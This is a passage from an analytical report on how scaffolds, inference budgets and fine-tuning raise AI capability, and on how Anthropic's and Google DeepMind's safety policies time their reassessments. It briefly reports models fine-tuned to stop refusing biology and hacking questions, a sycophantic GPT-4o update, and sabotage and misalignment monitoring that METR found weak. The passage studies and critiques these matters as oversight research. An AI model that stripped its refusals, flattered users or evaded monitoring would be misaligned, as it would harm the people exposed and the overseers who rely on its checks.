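Experiments on recent models have produced conflicting results on how much the scaffold matters. METR (2026) tested whether its own simple scaffolds were limiting models' performance. It had measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again, and that of GPT-5 in Triframe, where copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out. METR then ran the same models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models.

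Claude Code and Codex did no better than the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Some of the failures came from the products' design. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered further help when there was no user to respond, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code could stick to a plan that had stopped working. People normally use these products interactively and correct such mistakes, but METR's tasks allow no human input.

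METR did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained specially for Codex. A METR researcher doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling would equal about six months of progress at the pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The result therefore does not rule out differences large enough to matter to a safety buffer.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found that most differences in success rate between scaffolds were too small to distinguish from chance. But how runs failed depended on the scaffold. One tended to produce faulty reasoning and another got stuck in idle loops, and each pattern appeared with both models tested.

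*The Harness Effect* (2026), a blog post, reports a much larger difference. It cites second-hand figures in which Claude Opus scored 42% on CORE-Bench in a minimal scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, about a fivefold increase in the odds of success. These figures deserve less weight than METR's because they are second-hand. The two results need not conflict, since METR compared only competent scaffolds, while the CORE-Bench comparison starts from a minimal one. Replacing a poor scaffold with a decent one may improve performance much more than polishing a decent one.

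Models can also be trained to do some of what a scaffold does for them. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained student models to reproduce what a teacher model achieved inside a scaffold. Students the same size as the teacher performed worse than the teacher did with its scaffold. The gap narrowed or closed when students were larger, reasoned for longer or learned from simpler scaffolds. The paper attributes the gap to the limited kind of computation a model can carry out when it answers after little reasoning. If a widely believed mathematical conjecture is true, that computation cannot reproduce some of the searches a scaffold runs. Some of a new release's gain may therefore come from learning to do what a scaffold already did for the old model, and a simple scaffold may stop helping once a model can do the same work itself.

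### Same scaffold, more tokens

The evidence on inference compute is stronger, because one study varied it over a wide range. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 on five benchmarks. Every model used the same simple scaffold and had five runs per task in each of two conditions. The model received feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct in one condition, and only an acknowledgement in the other. In both, it could revise and resubmit, and it summarised its earlier work when its memory filled up. The study compared performance at the compute budgets evaluators usually allow with performance at much larger ones.

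| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Extended budget, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

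The rows test different increases in compute. The budget rose tenfold on FrontierMath but by less than half on TerminalBench, where all six models were still improving when their tokens ran out. HealthBench is the clearest case of a longer run not helping, since a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing. The averages also hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

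METR's experiment fits this pattern. When METR raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the model's time horizon barely changed. Evaluators already allow large budgets for software tasks like METR's.

Extra tokens helped much more on hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues included earlier AISI results from ten models on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. The Decoder reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. Claude Mythos Preview completed this 32-step simulated attack in some of its attempts, and a human expert would need about 20 hours to do so. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure and might have mistaken it for a lack of ability.

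Performance also depends on how a model spends its tokens. On HealthBench, splitting one long run into ten short ones raised the share of tasks with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%, although longer runs had not helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 when it didn't. These figures count a task as solved if any submission was correct, so they overstate the benefit to someone who can't tell which answer to trust. An attacker can usually tell whether an exploit has worked, while a person following advice on a laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks. This is one reason to expect extra compute to raise hacking risk faster than biological risk.

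The inference compute budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks they analysed in this way, and solved them more consistently on five, but used fewer tokens on only four. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while newer ones generally kept improving. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate the newest models' capabilities the most, making progress look slower than it is. Raising the budget from one year to the next would make progress look faster than it is, because some of the gain would come from the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations over the same wide range of budgets.

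AISI reached a similar conclusion about its trend in hacking ability, which it measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It points out that a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and it found faster progress when it allowed more tokens. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also hard to measure because they solved nearly all of the longest tasks in that test even within the limit. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

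Using more tokens doesn't always make up for a weaker model. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four Qwen3.5 models the same scaffold and up to 50 million tokens each to pack shapes into a small space. The largest model led at every budget. At 500,000 tokens, its Elo rating was already 525 points above the smallest model's, a gap that in chess means winning about 95% of the time. This was a single task with five trials per model, but it suggests that extra inference compute would not have let the smaller models match the largest.

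### Worst-case fine-tuning of an open model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and train further. Testing only the released version would have missed what an attacker could train it to do. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker able to spend millions of dollars on computing, and used OpenAI's most effective training methods.

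The model improved substantially on many of the biology tests, mostly because it no longer refused questions and used a web browser. It beat OpenAI's o3 model on one of the company's internal tests, by a single point, and did worse on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing.

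The hacking version's gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated networks without hints. Other methods, including more attempts per step, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, which OpenAI had tried to correct in earlier training.

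OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability, the level at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards, in either field. This conclusion applies to the methods of the time. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple scaffolds and small sets of training data, and they acknowledged that they might have fallen short of the model's maximum capability.

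The result also shows why the large gains from 2023 may not carry over to newer models. Many of the methods that Davidson and colleagues examined started from models with little post-training. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to reason and use tools, so fine-tuning could add less to its hacking ability. Fine-tuning could add more in biology, where the model had been refusing to do some of what it could do.

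### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, three weeks before GPT-5, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. It had no new generation number, but OpenAI treated it under its safety policy as more dangerous than any of its earlier products. ChatGPT agent combined the research abilities of deep research with the remote browser of Operator, both earlier OpenAI products. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also lists a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI described the underlying model as a new one in the same family as o3, so the model had changed as well as the scaffold.

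It was the first product that OpenAI classified as High for biological risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's threshold is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological threat. The company had no definitive evidence that the product met it, and the test results were mixed:

- On troubleshooting virology experiments, it scored no higher than earlier models.
- On finding errors in laboratory protocols, it scored highest of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42%.
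- On ten questions that required a thorough search of the literature, chosen because o3 usually failed them, it got four right, against an average of 1.5 for o3.
- On tasks that needed little searching, SecureBio found it roughly level with o3.

OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse. They found that it answered biology questions about as well as an expert, and thought it could compress days of research into minutes. It did worse when it had to act, partly because of technical faults. It also gave wrong details that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

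SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent included an accidental experiment on inference compute. During two of the tests, the product apparently changed. It began to answer after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds, instead of long chains of searching and running code, and its scores dropped below o3's. The product's name stayed the same, so the testers could no longer tell from it how much work the system was doing.

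Earlier models had been on the cusp of High, and OpenAI based its decision on the view that several increases could together cross the threshold even if each "may appear minor" alone. This is a sensible way to treat a series of small updates, because a developer that compares each system only with its predecessor may never find a step large enough to act on. The improvement was specific to biology, where finding and combining obscure sources helps. In hacking, the product performed about as well as o3 and stayed below High.

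When OpenAI launched its flagship, GPT-5, in August, it gave the reasoning model the same High classification in biology that it had already given a tool-using product.

### Falling prices

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Centre for the Governance of AI, October 2025), Toby Ord argued that rapid growth in the compute used to run deployed systems would make open-weight models somewhat less important and reduce the impact of the first human-level models. If a model needs expensive compute for each hard task, people who can't afford that compute can do less harm with it.

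An evaluation budget that comfortably exceeds what most users can spend may not do so for long, because prices are falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI finding that the token price of a given benchmark performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another. At the faster rate, a budget ten times larger than a user can afford becomes affordable in about nine months. At the slower rate, it takes about two years.

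These prices are for a given level of performance, and they fall partly because developers release smaller models that match older, larger ones. The price of a particular leading model may not fall as fast. This difference matters little for misuse, because an attacker can switch to any cheaper model that is capable enough and spend the savings on more attempts.

Running a model at home is the cheapest option. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier on several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Some of that growth will serve more users and some will allow longer runs, but the estimate does not separate the two.

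### How much testing can anticipate

A developer can reply that good testing avoids this problem. Davidson and colleagues recommended using the best available enhancements in any dangerous-capability test, and OpenAI tried custom training, scaffolds and special prompts on ChatGPT agent before launch. METR's results, though limited, support the reply, since two companies' own coding products showed no measurable improvement over simple scaffolds. A tester who uses a competent scaffold and a large budget has probably elicited most of the capability available at the time.

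A model stays in use after it is tested, and further training can make it more capable. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, made by further training V3's base model, in January 2025. R1 scored 6.6 points higher on the ECI, nearly six months' progress at the trend of 14 points a year. OpenAI had demonstrated reasoning models four months before R1, so a careful tester of V3 could have allowed for such a gain, but could not have measured it by testing V3 with the scaffolds then available.

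Setting e to 6.6 nearly doubles the safety buffer for six-monthly assessments, from about 8 points to about 15. Few later improvements will be as large as the introduction of reasoning. A company whose models already use reasoning can therefore reasonably choose a smaller figure, though nobody can know in advance how much smaller it should be.

For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as only a lower bound on a model's capability. The framework therefore adds safety margins, and OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. This passage does not quantify the margin, so outsiders can't check whether it would cover a fivefold gain from scaffolding.

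Davidson and colleagues thought developers could use a smaller buffer if they monitored how people used their models and responded to new enhancements. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for dangerous uses, limit access or switch off a tool. Once people have downloaded the weights of a model like gpt-oss, its developer can't do any of these things to their copies, so any allowance for later scaffolds and fine-tuning has to be made before release.

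## Anthropic: from compute-based triggers to scheduled risk reports

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic treated better fine-tuning and tools as a reason to test its models again. It has revised the policy at least eight times since. Until February 2026 it used two numerical triggers, one for growth in effective compute and one for elapsed time. It now publishes risk reports on a schedule, with extra analyses if it judges that a model is significantly more capable or more dangerous than earlier ones.

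### The intervals of 2023

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even if the increase came in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better techniques, and Anthropic planned to estimate it from measures such as the loss.

The fourfold trigger was meant to stop a training run from overshooting a capability threshold. Developers train models in discrete sizes, and thorough tests are slow and often need fine-tuning, so a model could become dangerous between tests. The three-month trigger covered fine-tuning, tools and similar improvements, which can accumulate without another large run. Anthropic also counted a model as dangerous if further post-training costing less than 1% of the total training cost would make it so, which is about the share Davidson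 and colleagues found most fine-tuning needs. If a model already in use proved more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and review how existing ones used it.

Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that its tests should give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would be dangerous. It tried to get this margin by making the tests sensitive. In its autonomy tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks triggered the warning.

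In the worst case, a model just misses the alarm level at one test and has four times the effective compute at the next. That leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, for training that continues while staff run the tests. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, the baseline Anthropic used to illustrate a doubled pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months and a further 1.5-fold increase takes about two months. Quarterly tests would therefore normally have come before the compute trigger. The trigger mattered more for a large new training run, which can far exceed the last tested model's effective compute well before the next quarterly test.

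### From three months to six

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and said the extra days had allowed better elicitation. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several answers, and that its tests in one field were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

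The three-day delay was minor, but Anthropic made an important change in response. Version 2.0, published at the same time, extended the interval between tests to six months. Anthropic explained that the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The missing techniques support this argument, since a rushed test that underestimates a model can be worse than a careful one run half as often.

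A longer interval between tests needs a wider buffer, though. If capability grows by 14 ECI points a year and a response takes a month, moving from three months to six widens the buffer needed from about 5 points to about 8. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in the same revision that lengthened the interval, because it did not think the science of evaluation could support a precise one. It instead asked its staff for informal forecasts of how much capability would improve through further training and elicitation before the next round of tests.

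By version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic had split the process in two. A quick preliminary assessment checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model performed better on automated tests in dangerous fields by an amount equal to a fourfold rise in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

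If a model met either condition, Anthropic aimed to complete the comprehensive assessment within about a month. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could order it. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no metric for the effect of such improvements.

This rule handled a series of small updates well because the starting point stayed fixed until the next comprehensive assessment. If each update multiplies effective compute by 1.5, the first three bring it to 1.5, 2.3 and 3.4 times the starting level, and the fourth brings it to 5.1 times, which triggers an assessment. Comparing each model only with the previous one would have shown a factor of 1.5 every time.

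The rule dealt less well with a sudden gain from post-training, such as the 6.6 ECI points that DeepSeek added between V3 and R1 in a month. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, so a company following the same rule could have measured no increase and had five months left before the time limit required an assessment. Unless its automated tests detected the gain, the company would have depended on its Responsible Scaling Officer to call for an assessment sooner.

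### Risk Reports and off-cycle updates

Anthropic dropped both numerical triggers in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under version 3.4, effective from 8 July, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whatever it releases in the meantime. Each report covers all models public on a chosen coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication.

A Risk Report also covers an internally deployed model if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier Risk Report, whether from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated AI research. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

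For each model, Anthropic presents test results, safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It may discuss similar models together. It must also say whether its decisions to use such internal models between reports still seem reasonable.

Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model between reports, called an off-cycle update, in two situations:

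- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, of the same two kinds, than all those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

Anthropic gives no number for "significantly" in either case. The table shows how the triggers have changed.

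| Version | Calendar | Change in a model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Every 3 months | Fourfold effective compute | The previous evaluation |
| 2.2, May 2025 | 6 months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation | Fourfold effective compute | The last comprehensively assessed model |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Public model "significantly more capable" | Models in the most recent Risk Report |
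| 3.4, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Public model "significantly more capable" | All models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |

The coverage date means that almost seven months can pass before a Risk Report has to include a new model. This would happen if Anthropic released the model the day after a coverage date, published the report for that date 30 days later, and then took the full six months to publish the next one. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July so that staff would not have to add very recent changes to a report at short notice. It wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than its system cards and to remain applicable for several months.

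### Small updates under the current rules

Suppose Anthropic regards a gain of 5 ECI points as significant. Every six weeks it releases a model that is 2 points better than the previous one, with a system card that discusses the model's risks. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would have compared each release with the models in the latest Risk Report. The third release would have been 6 points ahead of them and would have required an update.

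Under version 3.4, Anthropic counts a system card as an earlier public analysis. The baseline for comparison therefore moves up with every release, so no model is ever more than 2 points ahead and none requires an off-cycle update. Anthropic probably made this change in version 3.3, in May, since the changelog for that version lists a refined approach to off-cycle updates. The entry doesn't describe the refinement, though Anthropic also published a marked-up copy of the text.

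The Opus models released between February and July 2026 come close to this example. On Epoch AI's public scores, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 gained 1.0, 1.8 and 3.9 points over their predecessors. Each gain is below 5 points, but together they put Opus 5 more than 6 points above Opus 4.6. Anthropic also published a system card for the stronger Claude Mythos Preview in April. Under the current wording, this further raises the threshold for later models.

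The baseline for comparison moves up only when Anthropic publishes a risk analysis, which limits this loophole. If each system card is thorough, an off-cycle update would mostly repeat it. But Anthropic does not specify how much analysis is enough, so a card that relies mainly on a model's similarity to its predecessor might still raise the baseline. After several such cards, the conclusion about risk could rest on tests of a considerably weaker model.

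The reporting schedule limits this. In the example, Anthropic would release four models in six months, with a total gain of 8 points, and the next Risk Report would have to cover them all. Small gains in internal models also add up, because Anthropic compares those models with an earlier Risk Report, not with system cards, when deciding whether to include them.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, six months of improvements in elicitation were by themselves a reason to reassess an existing model. Anthropic must now present evaluations of each model in a Risk Report, but the policy does not explicitly require it to rerun old tests, so it could rely on results from before a better scaffold existed.

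The rule for public models also depends on capability alone. An update that made Claude more sycophantic but no more capable, much like OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, would not require an analysis before the next Risk Report. Anthropic knows that such changes can matter. It wrote in its first Risk Report, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that alignment is "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", and warned that its findings might therefore not apply to similar later models. The rule for internal models handles this better because it depends on risk, so it can account for worse behaviour as well as greater ability.

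### The case for a calendar

The main advantage of a fixed schedule is that nobody has to decide whether a particular change is large enough to require an assessment. A developer can't avoid a scheduled assessment by splitting its progress into small releases or giving an update a modest name. Scheduled assessments can also cover changes that involve no release, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, if assessors check for them.

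The disadvantage of a fixed schedule is that capability doesn't grow at a fixed rate. In six months, models gain 7 ECI points at a rate of 14 a year, but about 10 at the rate of about 20 a year that Anthropic's best public models sustained between June and November 2026. A trigger based on capability would bring the next assessment forward when progress sped up. Anthropic's earlier rule combined the two approaches, and as written the current one still does, but the part meant to respond to faster progress now depends on Anthropic's own view of what is significant.

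Mowshowitz thought three to six months was a long time when new models appeared every two months. He also asked how a company could assess capabilities meaningfully on a schedule unrelated to its releases. He found an answer in the requirement to publish an update for a significantly stronger model, and concluded that the schedule made much more sense in addition to other reports than instead of them. But he was writing about version 3.0, which compared new models with those in the latest Risk Report. His answer is weaker under version 3.4, where a series of modest improvements may never require an update.

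In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund welcomed the new reports' coverage of internal models, since a model can be dangerous before its public release. They knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions about such models in a structured way. Their main reservation about the reports was that Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a report covered a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and also left out important information. Since version 3.2, Anthropic must also obtain a review whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests one.

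This reservation applies to the triggers too. Anthropic measured effective compute itself under the old policy, so outsiders could not verify the result either, although they could at least have asked whether the figure was above or below four.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's stated reasons for version 3.0 mostly concerned what to do after finding a danger, and only partly when to look for one. It argued that overall risk depends on what every developer does, and that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

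Williams and Freund describe a second reason, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, elaborated on it in a blog post. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could have obliged the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky considers it an advantage that a Risk Report can't block anything, whatever its conclusions. Mowshowitz agrees that this makes an honest and complete report more likely, but he strongly objects that the policy no longer requires a model to pass any check before release.

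This is a reasonable argument for separating risk reports from release decisions, but it doesn't justify dropping the fourfold trigger. Anthropic could have kept that trigger and required only a report when a model reached it. The problems with measuring effective compute are a better argument for dropping it. Anthropic had already called the measurement an open research question in version 2.2 and said it might replace the metric.

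Anthropic also weakened its commitment to pause. In version 1.0, it had promised to stop training if a model set off the alarm before the necessary safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 removed the general commitment not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund thought this made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. They were less troubled than other critics, partly because an escape clause had always made the commitment conditional and partly because they had doubted Anthropic would pause. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

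In response to readers, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It also keeps narrower commitments to delay, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

Anthropic could have changed the triggers or weakened the commitment to pause without doing both. But both changes affect the safety buffer, which in 2023 was meant to leave room to stop before a model became dangerous. If a finding no longer requires the company to stop, there is less pressure to make it early. Anthropic has not stated what margin its present schedule is meant to protect.

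Anthropic also explained the two changes in timing differently. The policy's changelog lists the move from three months to six as a separate entry and gives a reason for it. For version 3.0, it describes only a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation elsewhere.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of companies' frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what changed. Anthropic's account did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its policy, and for 27 of those 58 it did not indicate the kind of commitment affected. Across companies, revisions repeatedly removed numbers from commitments about triggers and thresholds, as happened with Anthropic's fourfold rule. These figures are only indirect evidence about the timing of tests, because Zhu puts timing and thresholds in one category. Language models did much of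 the coding of changes, and no second person independently checked it.

### The schedule in practice

Anthropic began writing separate risk reports before it adopted the schedule. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Because the promise compared each new model with Opus 4.5, a series of small improvements could not have shifted the baseline.

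The first Risk Report under the new system appeared later that month. According to Mowshowitz, it was 104 pages long and covered four dangers: familiar chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. Its analysis of sabotage focused on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic called the risk from that model "very low but not negligible". The report also described the safeguards on models going back to Claude Sonnet 4.

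The report also covered Claude Gov, which Anthropic had made by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4.5 to refuse fewer requests. Anthropic found no cause for greater concern. Claude Gov is a useful test of the system's scope because a fine-tune for government customers could easily have been left out of a policy that covered only flagship launches.

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day version 3.0 and its rule for internal models took effect. If Anthropic had determined that day that the model posed significant additional risks, it would have had to publish a discussion within 30 days, by 26 March. It announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. But the 30 days run from the company's determination, and the policy sets no limit on how long that may take after staff start using a model. These dates therefore don't show that Anthropic missed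 a deadline, and outsiders can't tell whether an update is late if they know only when internal use began.

Anthropic soon began releasing models faster than it published risk reports. Between the February report and the end of July, it introduced Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its counterpart Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, and Opus 5. For much of that time, the only current assessments were in system cards and similar documents.

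In a later Risk Report, which covered the situation as of July 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

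If the risk is considered low mainly because a model's abilities are limited, each more capable model weakens that conclusion, even if nothing else has changed. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 by the time METR's review appeared.

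## Google DeepMind: deciding when an update needs a new assessment

Google DeepMind compares each model update with the last version it tested fully, and repeats the full tests if the difference is large enough to affect safety. It has no schedule for individual models, whereas Anthropic now reports on its models' risks mainly on a schedule. Google DeepMind's rules are in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which took its current form on 17 April.

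### The procedure in version 3.1

Google calls its main capability thresholds critical capability levels. A model that reaches one could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research. Version 3.1 added two lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for significant but not severe harm. One covers the same four types of weapons, and the other covers a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight.

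A model goes through these steps:

1. Before the first release of a new frontier model outside the company, Google carries out a critical capability assessment. This is the full assessment, in which testers work through specific threats to find out how close the model is to each threshold.
2. When a later round of post-training ends, Google carries out a "material capability change assessment" on various checkpoints. It considers each checkpoint's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks.
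3. If a checkpoint has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, Google considers whether the gain could materially undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It may run lighter versions of the threat tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds.
4. If the gain could undermine those reasons, the new version needs a full assessment of its own.

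A gain in capability therefore does not by itself require a new assessment. Suppose Google accepted a model's risk because the model could not guide a novice through the hardest laboratory steps in making a pathogen. That reason would still hold after an update that made the model much better at geometry, but it might not after one that made it much better at troubleshooting experiments.

Google also treats checkpoints as versions of one model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, whatever they are named. A model from a new training run would need a full assessment even if Google called it Gemini 4.1, and a "Gemini 5" made by further training an existing model would count as an update. This definition is clearer than the undefined "generations" in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds, but outsiders often don't know which releases share a training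 run.

The definition also makes Google rely heavily on the check after post-training. DeepSeek's R1 would have counted as an update to V3 under this definition, even though it scored 6.6 ECI points higher, so only the change assessment could have led to a new full assessment.

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) already distinguished a model's first release from later versions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the GovAI team, describes the change assessments as new. The post welcomes the clearer account of when and how Google reassesses new versions, and links it to the company's legal obligations. EU rules use similar wording.

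### Alert thresholds and faster progress

Google sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, leaving a safety buffer between the two in case a model reaches the critical level before the next full assessment. Google gives no figure for the buffer, and its glossary places alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is still acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That makes sense when a test was too easy and the model reached the threshold too soon. But it also lets Google change a threshold after a model has reached it, and Google does not commit to getting outside approval first.

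Google's wording allows it to run the threat tests more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the buffer, but doesn't require it to do either. If progress sped up from 14 to 20 ECI points a year, a company testing every six months would have to increase the 8-point buffer calculated earlier to about 12 points. It could instead keep the 8-point buffer and test roughly every four months.

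The buffer also has to cover better elicitation. Google tries to test models with the scaffolds and inference compute that people are likely to use with them later. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect outsiders to put in much more effort than it does. It may also use evidence of how much its models are speeding up its own work when it assesses this area.

The change assessment normally follows post-training, so a better scaffold or a larger inference budget for an unchanged model would not trigger one. Google monitors its models after release and could notice the effects then. A change in behaviour without a gain in capability, like GPT-4o's in April 2025, would also not meet the conditions for a new full assessment. Google partly covers this case with periodic assessments of misalignment risk, which can take a model's tendencies into account, but it promises them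 only for models that have reached the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

Google requires a full assessment for external release, so a model can be in use inside the company before it has had one. Google says, however, that it manages risk throughout development. Once a model reaches one of the thresholds for AI research or misalignment, Google must also find the remaining risk acceptable before using it internally for high-risk work, such as automating AI research.

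### Six small updates

Suppose Google treated a gain of 4 points on some capability scale as material, and then released six updates that each added 3 points. Suppose also that every material gain could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. The results depend on which earlier version Google uses for comparison:

| Update | Total gain since the start | Gain over the previous update | Gain over the last fully assessed checkpoint | New full assessment under Google's rule |
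|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 6 | 18 | 3 | 6 | Yes |

The framework compares each update with the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment, so the second update already counts as material. If Google compared each update only with the previous one, none would count, even though the sixth would be 18 points ahead of the last fully assessed checkpoint, more than a year's progress at 14 points a year.

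Google changes the baseline only after another full assessment. If lighter tests had cleared the second update, Google would still compare the third with the original model, and the gain would be 9 points. Anthropic's current rule for updates between scheduled reports is weaker in this respect, because any public analysis of a model's risks can raise the baseline. But Anthropic also reports on a schedule, whether or not an update triggers an assessment, and Google has no such schedule.

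A trigger of this kind changes the calculation of the safety buffer. If every gain of m points brings a new assessment, m replaces gD, the gain between assessments, in the earlier formula:

buffer ≥ m + gL + e

If m is 4 points and a response takes one month, with no allowance for better elicitation, the buffer is about 5 points, compared with 8 for tests every six months. The buffer also depends less on the pace of progress, because faster progress brings the next assessment forward.

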